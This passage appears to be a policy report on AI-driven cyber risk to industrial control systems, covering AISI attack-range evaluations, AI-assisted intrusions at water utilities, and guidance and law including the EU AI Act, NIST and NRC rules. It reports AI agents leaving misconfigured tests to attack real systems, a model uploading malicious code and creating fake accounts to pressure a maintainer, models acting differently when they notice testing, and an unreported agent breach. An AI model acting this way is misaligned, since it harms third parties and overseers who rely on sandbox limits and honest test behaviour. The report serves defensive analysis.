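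In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It could not complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that this does not necessarily mean the model is weak with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the IT sections. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, the first time any model had finished Cooling Tower.

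Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run plant would be. The networks were small and undefended, the models started with a foothold inside, and actions that would set off alarms carried no penalty. However, AISI capped the amount of text each model could process and expects that a higher cap would have produced better results.

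AISI also tests models on shorter, self-contained hacking tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, a pace that would make the tasks almost six times as long within a year. Mythos Preview then beat that trend. The estimate relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test was too easy to measure its ability properly. Even if the true pace is half as fast, a controller installed today will face attackers very different from those its designers planned for, long before it is replaced.

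### Zero Energy

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, not a power station as its name might suggest. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had planted a weak route in earlier ranges for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. It states in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the aim was to test whether models can discover a route on their own.

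Two of them did so in every completed run, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The widely reported figures of five hours and $50 describe GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. At that model's median cost, an attacker could try 100 such networks for $16,800.

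The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI calls this original security research, and had not previously seen models do it on its ranges. Defenders who block only known techniques would have trouble with an attacker that works this way.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a detailed account of the test conditions, some of which helped the models and some of which held them back:

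| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Automated security controls, but no team watching and responding | Made the attack easier |
| A setup error that gave more access to internal systems than AISI intended | Made it easier |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off | Made it easier than for an ordinary customer |
| No login credentials | Made it harder |
| No internet access | Made it harder |
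| A small network without cloud systems or real users | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but less to search |

Because of the setup error, the test provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. It shows what a model can do once an attacker has a foothold, such as the infected office computer at Kudankulam. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

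Zero Energy's lack of a security team probably matters more. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, scored GPT-6 Astra at 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the new model scored 52% and the old one 51%. These scores suggest that models have become better at getting through a network but not at avoiding notice. A utility with someone watching its network overnight may therefore have a much better chance of catching an attack than Zero Energy had.

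Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas AISI describes Zero Energy as following many good defensive practices. The two findings are compatible, because Irregular's hardest targets may have been harder and the setup error gave AISI's models a head start. They matter for OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk, a rating it gives to models that can, among other things, carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI considers its result evidence for that rating. One simulated network is limited evidence for such a broad claim, but it makes sense for a safety rating to err on the high side.

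The public version of the model should be harder to misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Account monitoring would still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in 12, and an attacker can avoid both protections by using an open-weight model.

### An attempt on a water utility in Monterrey

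The best-documented case of an attacker using AI against infrastructure comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder attacked nine government organisations, including Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Gambit Security uncovered the campaign and asked the industrial security firm Dragos to assess the danger to the utility's equipment, according to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks Are No Longer Theoretical*.

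Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at a utility who was looking for data to steal and had shown no interest in pumps or valves. Claude, which had written the intruder's 17,000-line attack program, identified the gateway to the utility's industrial systems as a valuable target, and the intruder told it to attack. Claude tried to guess passwords, but the utility's passwords were strong enough to stop it. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder ever saw anything beyond the gateway.

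In this case, the model supplied knowledge the intruder lacked, since a data thief may not recognise an industrial gateway or know why it matters. Such ignorance has helped protect industrial sites, but it now offers less protection. An ordinary precaution still defeated the attack on the industrial equipment, so the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than TeckNexus's claim that the barrier to such attacks has "dropped dramatically". *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a separate test, which found that Claude could also help hackers develop strategies against the controllers that water utilities use.

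### The attacks on US water systems

In late July and early August 2026, intruders compromised at least 36 US water utilities. The security company Anomali attributes this figure to the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in its timeline of the armed conflict between the United States and Iran, which began in February. Anomali lists more than 30 affected systems in Minnesota and 300,000 affected customers in Georgia. "Affected" could mean anything from losing water to receiving a precautionary notice, so the customer count is a poor measure of physical damage.

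Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that suspicion fell on groups linked to Iran. Anomali suspects CyberAv3ngers, which the US government has tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, of the Minnesota attacks. The timing fits, and the group had broken into controllers at US water utilities in 2023. But both sources describe a suspicion, and an attacker who wanted to escalate a war would have reason to imitate a known Iranian group.

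The evidence that AI helped comes mainly from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a warning that the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued in August. A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps. The agencies found attackers using AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, according to a passage quoted in Paganini's *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026). The attackers looked for controllers that were exposed to the internet and running outdated software.

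The claim that attackers used AI is well sourced, since it comes from five agencies with access to the victims' systems. But the passage describes only "reconnaissance and capability development" and doesn't attribute any interruption of water service to an AI-written script. Anomali reports that the Minnesota attackers communicated with controllers of the same Siemens family, so a connection is plausible. These accounts don't show that the attackers needed AI, and the 2023 intrusions suggest that they could have managed without it.

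Siemens told Smart Industry that the agencies had described no new vulnerabilities in its controllers, only new techniques against devices that might be badly configured or insecurely operated. A spokesman confirmed that these techniques at least partly involved the reported use of AI-generated code. Smart Industry's headline, *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, therefore suggests a larger role for AI than Siemens described. Exposed controllers were already vulnerable, but AI makes it quicker to find many of them and to write code that works on each.

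### Britain's forecast to 2028

Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, warned in November 2026 of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as blaming old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a vast scale, rather than a new form of attack. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

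Horne was more specific in an earlier speech, saying that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. "Likely" here means a 55% to 75% chance, because NCSC assessments follow the British intelligence community's probability scale. In its previous forecast, which ran to 2027, the NCSC saw only a "realistic possibility", or 40% to 50%, that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences did not keep up. The two forecasts concern different events, but the newer one is clearly more pessimistic.

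Most of the attackers Horne has in mind already have money and skill. Hostile states were behind three-quarters of attacks on UK critical infrastructure over the previous year, and behind 200 in five months, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. AI adds less to these attackers' knowledge than it did to the Monterrey intruder's, but it lets them attack more sites at once. The NCSC concludes in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

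Some of the forecast rise may have begun. When Horne spoke on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws that software makers were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The passages Martin quotes give no count, and more attacks with AI need not mean more attacks in total. The agency attributed the rise to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Real attackers in 2026 were therefore doing less than the Astra models did on Zero Energy, though the cheap models will presumably improve.

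### Agents that left their tests

Other break-ins were unintended. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases they used basic means, such as exposed login details.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains Anthropic's cases in detail. In four incidents, testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet. The models attacked real outside systems, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt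 to conceal anything.

These incidents involved both human error and bad behaviour by the models, and people disagree about which deserves more attention. Smart Industry's *Attack chain glue* describes two test incidents in which a model treated a real system as part of its simulated task, and concludes that isolating tests from real systems is a critical security control. On that view, correct configuration and honest instructions would have prevented the incidents.

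*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July test in which Mythos 5, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI judged that no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use.

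Other companies' models behave in similar ways. According to Constantin (2026), GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain in 29.2% of AISI's simulations, inventing identities and submitting malicious code to imitation open-source projects (*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It touched no real systems in these tests.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, and neither its own monitoring nor OpenAI had alerted it before then. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

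### Giving an agent access to a plant's network

Suppose a utility hires a contractor to look for weaknesses in its maintenance network. The contractor copies the network, tells an AI agent that everything it can reach is a test system, and leaves the agent running overnight. One server in the copy still holds a password that works on the real network, and nobody has removed a remote-access link that a technician set up last year. The agent finds both and carries on with its task. Unlike Copilot in EchoLeak, the agent has not followed a planted instruction, and no one involved meant the utility harm.

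The contractor's mistake was to describe a boundary without checking that it existed. Before the agent starts, someone should try to reach the real network from the machine it will use. No password in the copy should work anywhere else. The instructions still need to be accurate and to say when the agent must stop. But AISI's replay shows that even an explicit statement about a real target may not restrain a model, so the network has to enforce the limit. The agent should also have no control over the logs of its actions.

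If the agent gets out anyway, the utility must find out in time to respond. If detection took three months, a water system could run with altered settings for that long. A contract can require the vendor to report an incident within hours, but the vendor may not notice it, so the utility also needs its own alarms on the systems the agent is supposed to leave alone. Such alarms seem to have a fair chance of working, since the Astra models had mediocre evasion scores.

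### Finding flaws faster than plants can fix them

The skills that let a model break into a network also let it find flaws before attackers do. Horne said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, Horne said, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in devices from phones to industrial equipment, had patched more than 1,000 in a month. A software company can have a model search its source code, which outside attackers usually lack, and fix a flaw before anyone else knows about it.

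That advantage belongs mainly to organisations that can install the fixes. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. An office can come close to this, but an operator of industrial equipment often has to wait for an outage before patching.

Suppose a plant can update certain controllers only when it shuts down to refuel, every 18 months. A flaw published at a random time then stays unpatched for nine months on average. If researchers publish two flaws a month in this equipment, about 18 are unpatched at any time. If AI raises the number to ten a month, about 90 are. The equipment has the same flaws as before, but attackers know about many more of them, and a model can help them turn a published flaw into a working attack.

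The consultant Patrick Miller argues in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) that operators who cannot patch within three days should concentrate on reducing internet exposure, the one timeline they control. This advice fits the water attacks well, because taking a controller off the public internet can take a day, needn't involve any change to the controller itself, and would have hidden the device from the scans that the five agencies describe. It helps less once an intruder has a foothold inside, as the models on Zero Energy had from the start. Plants therefore still need barriers between office and control networks, and someone to notice when an intruder probes them.

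Defenders could also let agents respond to attacks at machine speed, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In a water plant, for example, a defender's agent that wrongly cuts off a controller may stop the pumps, while an attacker whose agent guesses wrong loses a few dollars and tries again. The defender's agent would also need broad access to the control network, and such access proved hard to contain in the summer's tests.

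An AI agent can search for flaws more safely away from the running plant, because merely scanning an old controller can crash it. The operator can instead give the agent a spare device on a bench, along with copies of the device's software and settings. The agent's findings then go to an engineer, who can remove an unnecessary connection within days and schedule the patch for the next outage.

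## Guidance and law for AI in industrial control systems

Connecting AI to equipment in service is riskier than letting an AI agent probe a spare controller on a bench, which poses no risk to a utility's customers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives detailed official advice on how to make that connection. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its disclaimer states that it imposes no requirements and that following it is voluntary. The EU AI Act will place binding duties on some of the same systems, but not before December 2027.

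### Four principles

The agencies sort the equipment at an industrial site into levels. Sensors and valves are at level 0, controllers at level 1, control-room screens at level 2, site-wide records at level 3, and office networks at levels 4 and 5. Machine learning that makes predictions from plant data typically runs at levels 0 to 3. LLMs typically run on the office networks, perhaps using data exported from operational technology (OT).

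The first principle is to understand AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC list risks that include prompt injection, needless alarms that distract operators, and drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the plant changes. Staff who rely on AI may also forget how to run the equipment without it. The agencies therefore want operators to practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the feel of a vibrating machine. They also want responsibility clearly divided between the operator, the AI developer and the equipment supplier.

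The second principle is to consider whether AI suits the job, since an established technology may do it with less risk. In the agencies' hypothetical example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the company sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and limits how much of the network's capacity the data may use.

The second principle also covers vendor transparency. Operators should ask vendors to list the software components in a product, disclose where its model runs, and promise to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. The contract should specify whether the vendor may train on the plant's data. Operators should also be able to switch off AI features, and should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. The agencies favour designs in which the OT network pushes readings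 out to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing access to the OT network.

The third principle covers governance and testing. Operators should first test an AI system on separate equipment, starting with simple simulations and moving on to realistic trials with real hardware. They should try it in the live plant only after these trials, and treat that stage as further testing. They should also include AI in their existing security audits, or obtain proof that the vendor carries out such audits. The agencies acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mostly concern IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial sites require.

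The fourth principle is to build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The plant should log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity clearly distinct from any human user's. People should approve important actions, and the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's performance falls below a set threshold. Incident plans need steps for attacks on the AI and for ordinary failures, including how to bypass the AI.

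### The sentence about language models

The agencies' most strongly worded guidance is that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

This stops just short of a ban, because "almost certainly" leaves room for an exception, though the agencies do not describe any. By "safety" they always mean physical safety, so the sentence covers a decision to keep a pump running at a dangerous pressure but not a summary of maintenance records. It refers to making safety decisions, and it is unclear whether that includes an LLM that only advises a person, since an operator who always follows the advice has in practice let the LLM decide.

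### Pump settings at a water plant

Suppose a town's water plant pumps treated water to a hilltop tank that holds 2,000 cubic metres. The town uses 100 cubic metres an hour. An AI system forecasts demand and recommends when to run the pumps, so that they run mostly when electricity is cheap. The guidance doesn't discuss this case, but its advice can be applied to four possible designs:

| Design | How it fares under the guidance |
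|---|---|
| Readings flow out one way, a predictive model recommends settings, and an operator enters them | Permitted, and closest to what the agencies recommend |
| The model changes pump speeds itself, within fixed limits | Possible, but the agencies advise caution and points where a person can step in |
| A cloud service changes pump speeds through a permanent connection into the control network | Discouraged, because of both the connection and the lack of human approval |
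| An LLM decides whether to override a high-pressure alarm | "Almost certainly" ruled out |

In the first design, the operator compares the recommendation with the tank gauge before entering it. A simple switch also starts the pumps whenever the tank falls to 600 cubic metres, whatever the model recommends. If the tank holds 1,600 cubic metres and the model wrongly recommends leaving the pumps off all day, the water takes ten hours to fall to that level. That leaves plenty of time for someone to notice the error, and if nobody does, the switch starts the pumps.

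Human approval helps less with fast events. Stopping a large pump abruptly can send a pressure wave through the pipes within seconds and burst one. The controller should therefore limit how quickly a pump can change speed, no matter who or what gives the order. The agencies also note, more generally, that when AI acts directly on equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

The one-way link also has a gap, because the operator uses the model's output to set the pumps. An intruder on the office network could put a harmful schedule on the operator's screen, and after 300 sensible ones the operator may enter it without much thought. The fixed limits on the controller are then a better defence than the approval step, provided the low-level switch has its own sensor and doesn't depend on readings an intruder could falsify.

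The agencies ask operators to set thresholds but don't supply values, so each operator must decide, for example, how low a tank's level may fall, how many bad recommendations are acceptable and how long to test. This is reasonable because a value that suits one plant could be dangerous at another. But a utility that has tested its model for a year and one that has only read the vendor's audit certificate could both claim to follow the guidance.

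### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI in Annex III. They include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Act's preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

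Whether the pump scheduler is a safety component therefore depends on how the plant uses it. If it only saves electricity while independent switches protect the tank, the utility has a good argument that it isn't one. If the plant relies on it to keep the pressure high enough to stop dirty groundwater seeping into the pipes, it probably is.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. However, Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a user takes on those duties by adapting someone else's AI system to a high-risk purpose. A utility that set up a general office chatbot to judge pressure alarms could therefore take on a provider's legal obligations without intending to.

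Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their lives. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, for example through backup systems or fail-safe plans. For cybersecurity, providers must take suitable measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples, tampering with the model and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not name prompt injection, but its requirement to protect systems against outsiders who try to alter their outputs should cover it.

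The Act's requirements are close in substance to the joint guidance, and "appropriate" is no more precise than the agencies' thresholds, which have no numbers. But under the guidance a buyer has to demand information and security from the vendor, whereas the Act says the vendor must provide them to every buyer or risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

These duties have not started. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, has until August 2028. The EU Council gave the amending law its final approval in June (EUbusiness, 2026, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*). The obligations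 on risk management, data and human oversight in the Annex III categories are unchanged (Mills, 2026).

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the amendment a missed opportunity, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only given itself more time. For water and power customers, the delay raises the opposite concern, that the Act will demand too little. Under the 2024 text, most systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2030. Because OT equipment lasts so long, a private utility that installs a pressure monitor in November 2027 might run it into the 2040s without the provider ever having to meet Article 15.

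### NIST's unfinished work

The United States has no comparable federal law, and NIST's voluntary documents on AI in infrastructure are still in preparation. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile adapts NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to one field, here sectors such as energy, water and transport. It is meant to help operators specify what they need from suppliers, including predictable behaviour, resistance to attack, and systems that fail safely or lose performance gradually. One example is plant monitoring that is hardened against hostile inputs and checks whether conditions have moved outside the range for which the model was verified. That would suit the pump scheduler, whose forecasts might fail in a drought unlike any in its training data. The concept note describes what the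 profile should contain and includes a request for public input, but sets no tests or pass marks.

A second project would give operators a list of security controls. NIST already publishes a large catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and an overlay selects and adapts those that matter for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five planned overlays, for language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project dropped "AI" from its name in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead. The predictive AI overlay would be the most relevant to the pump scheduler. The most recent text on the project's page is an outline of that overlay from January, which NIST circulated for discussion before writing a first public draft.

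NIST is further along with its main OT guide. In September, it released a draft of the guide's fourth revision, which adds material on water systems, and took comments until 30 November. Advice on handling AI incidents is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people that discussed gaps in preparedness, and lists an update of the agency's incident response guidelines as future work. A utility writing an incident plan for its AI currently has to rely mainly on the 2025 joint guidance.

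### Zero trust without locking out the operators

In April 2026, CISA published a more practical guide, *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. It covers OT networks in general, but its advice is directly relevant to what happens if an intruder takes over an AI system. Zero trust means no user or device gets access just because it is already inside the network. The network checks identity and context continually, and its designers assume an intruder has already got in.

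Applying the office version of zero trust everywhere in OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible", according to the guide. Many old controllers cannot check a user's identity, so operators should put the checks around them. Operators can route all remote access through a single hardened computer that requires a second form of identification, and enable vendor accounts only during agreed maintenance windows. The office and control networks should have separate login systems, so an intruder who steals a password from the pump scheduler's office server cannot use it on the pumps.

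Some of the advice loosens security for the sake of safety. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable", because an operator who cannot log in during a flood may be unable to stop a pump. It advises plants to keep emergency accounts and monitor them closely. The guide also generally recommends digital signatures over full encryption inside control networks. If a signature's certificate expires, the equipment can still read the message and keep running.

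The guide also shows a limit of the earlier advice to log everything an AI system does. Older OT devices often keep few records, so operators may know what the AI recommended but not what a pump then did. Robert Lee, chief executive of Dragos, argues that industry is adopting AI faster than it is learning to monitor its control networks (Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*). Dragos sells such monitoring, so Lee has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but CISA's account of the missing records supports it.

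Operators should also decide in advance who may disconnect which systems. Shutting down may be the best choice if an intruder reaches the network that runs safety equipment, but an infected workstation with no connection to the process may not justify stopping anything. Deciding this in advance has become more urgent as attackers use AI agents. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 3 December 2026) reports new CISA guidance, issued after intrusions in government and critical infrastructure, that urges tighter access controls and advance authorisation. Advance authorisation is presumably meant to let staff act without waiting for a manager's permission while an agent moves through the network.

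### What a small utility can manage

The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 3,300 people. A utility that small may have a handful of operators and an outside contractor who looks after its computers. The joint guidance recommends that it review contracts, build a test system, log the AI's behaviour, commission test attacks on it and retrain staff. CISA's zero-trust guide adds a quarterly review of incident plans and a yearly exercise. The joint guidance thanks unnamed Australian infrastructure operators, but the only organisations it thanks by name are BP and five technology and security companies, none of which resembles a small water utility.

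CISA partly accepts the objection. It warns that a tool for listing every device on an OT network, or testing patches away from the live plant, may cost too much. It suggests instead that operators concentrate on the most important parts of the network and ask vendors how they test. But a utility with 3,000 customers has little power to make a large vendor answer, let alone change a contract.

Operators may not even be able to fall back on manual control. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The survey isn't specific to small utilities, and a simple plant may be easier to run by hand than a refinery. The pump scheduler could also fall back on an ordinary timer, which requires much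 less work from staff, but the timer won't help if an attack also disables the controllers.

One reply is that a small utility doesn't have to install AI. Suppose it spends $60,000 a year on electricity for pumping, and the AI scheduler would save 10%, or $6,000. If checking and testing the system takes 400 hours at $100 an hour, the savings would take almost seven years to cover that $40,000, not counting the price of the software. The utility should then keep its timer, under the guidance's second principle. That avoids the risks of its own AI, but not the risks from attackers who use AI, like those suspected in the summer's attacks on water systems.

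Utilities can reduce the cost by sharing the work. If 300 of the 400 hours concern the product rather than the site, 20 utilities that buy the same scheduler can split those 300 hours. Each then needs 15 shared hours and 100 of its own, which cost $11,500, and the savings cover that in about two years. However, a mistake in the shared review, or a breach at the shared vendor, affects all 20 towns.

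Utilities already receive some shared resources. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, sent them CISA's zero-trust guide the day after its release (WaterISAC's *CISA Guidance* (2026)). CISA also maintains Malcolm, a free tool for monitoring network traffic that can interpret common industrial protocols. But utilities still need someone to read the guide and respond to Malcolm's findings, even overnight. A regional team that monitored the networks of many small utilities would help more.

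Such a team needs money. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition in November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, including better funding for operators with few resources. It is based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The coalition represents companies that sell OT security products and would gain from public spending on them. But utilities do lack staff, and grants that pay only for equipment would not fix that.

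Legal duties on vendors, like those in the EU, would also help the smallest buyers most, because they are the least able to negotiate. NIST's planned profile could give these buyers standard wording for their demands. Sheh and Stanley intend the profile to offer practical steps for people at any level of AI expertise.

The objection applies to the full programme, but not to every part of it. A small utility can take its controllers off the public internet, refuse any AI product that needs permanent access to them, and have its contractor set fixed limits on pumps and tank levels. It can also run the plant by hand for one weekend a year. That means paying some overtime, but the staff learn whether they could get through the first 48 hours without their computers.

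## How nuclear regulators treat AI and its cybersecurity

US nuclear plants have had a binding cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, since 2009, while the 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary for water and power utilities. The rule doesn't mention AI. The NRC holds that it mostly doesn't need to, because it requires a level of protection whatever technology a plant uses. Whether this approach works for AI depends first on which computers the rule covers.

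### Which computers the rule covers

eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, the government's online text of the rule, requires "high assurance" that a plant has protected certain computers against cyberattacks. The protection must hold against the design basis threat, the most capable attacker that the NRC requires a plant to withstand. The rule covers computers associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness, and support systems whose compromise would harm one of those functions. A plant has to guard them against attacks that alter or expose data, block access to it, or disrupt equipment.

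Each plant analyses its own systems and lists the ones it must protect, which the NRC calls critical digital assets. The NRC approves the plant's cybersecurity plan, but the detailed analysis can stay at the plant, where inspectors examine it periodically. If a plant decides a new AI tool doesn't belong on the list, the NRC may not see the reasoning until an inspection.

The NRC has settled several disputes about the rule's scope in favour of wider coverage. According to NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), the commissioners interpreted the rule in 2010 to cover equipment outside the reactor systems, such as turbines, where it could affect radiological safety. In 2012 the agency objected to an industry document that could be read as excluding test and maintenance equipment for safety systems. The Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned in 2014 to narrow the rule,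 and the NRC (2021) refused seven years later.

Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable way to comply, but it isn't binding. Plants may use another approved method, such as the Nuclear Energy Institute's guide. The security controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71 come largely from NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue for which NIST is now drafting AI overlays. The guide divides a plant's networks into five security levels, according to Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. One-way outbound links protect the most sensitive levels.

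The rule's wording suggests different answers for different AI systems:

| AI system | Likely position under 10 CFR 73.54 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Document search on the office network, such as NIVA | Outside | No safety or security function depends on it directly |
| Model that operators rely on to judge whether a safety pump is fit for service | Inside | It supports a safety function |
| The same model on copied data, used only as an extra check | Arguable | It could mislead staff, but the required instruments and tests remain |
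| Assistant that drafts settings for the reactor protection system | Arguable | It resembles test equipment, but a person carries the settings across |

The assistant that drafts settings is the hardest case. The rule covers a technician's calibration laptop because an attacker could use it to corrupt a safety system. A hijacked assistant could also produce a wrong setting, but a technician would have to read it from a screen and type it in. A plant could reasonably argue that its normal review of procedures deals with this risk. If the argument succeeds, the plant doesn't have to apply the rule's security controls to the assistant or evaluate the cybersecurity effects of each update before installing it.

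A separate rule gives the most sensitive security data more protection from AI office assistants by requiring plants to store and process Safeguards Information, such as guard and alarm plans, only on standalone computers. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would let authorised staff view this information from networked computers while the files stayed on a protected system. The accompanying draft guidance would discuss precautions for phone calls about the information, including turning off transcription. The change could make it easier to connect an AI assistant to these files, and the assistant would then have to give each user only the information that user needs to know.

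### What the NRC's own review found

In June 2023 the NRC began reviewing whether its rules were adequate for AI, and the results came out in October 2024. The NRC reports that the review covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found the framework "generally sufficient" for AI, though clarification or more guidance might help in some areas.

Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, gives more detail in slides presented for the NRC group that followed up the review. The contractor, Southwest Research Institute, had identified 71 guides with potential gaps, or at most about one in seven. The gaps fall into eight categories:

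- manual actions that a guide takes for granted
- special computations
- tests before and at start-up that may leave out AI
- conditions for people in the plant when it runs autonomously
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting
- software for critical applications
- support for radiation safety
- a miscellaneous group that includes training and human factors

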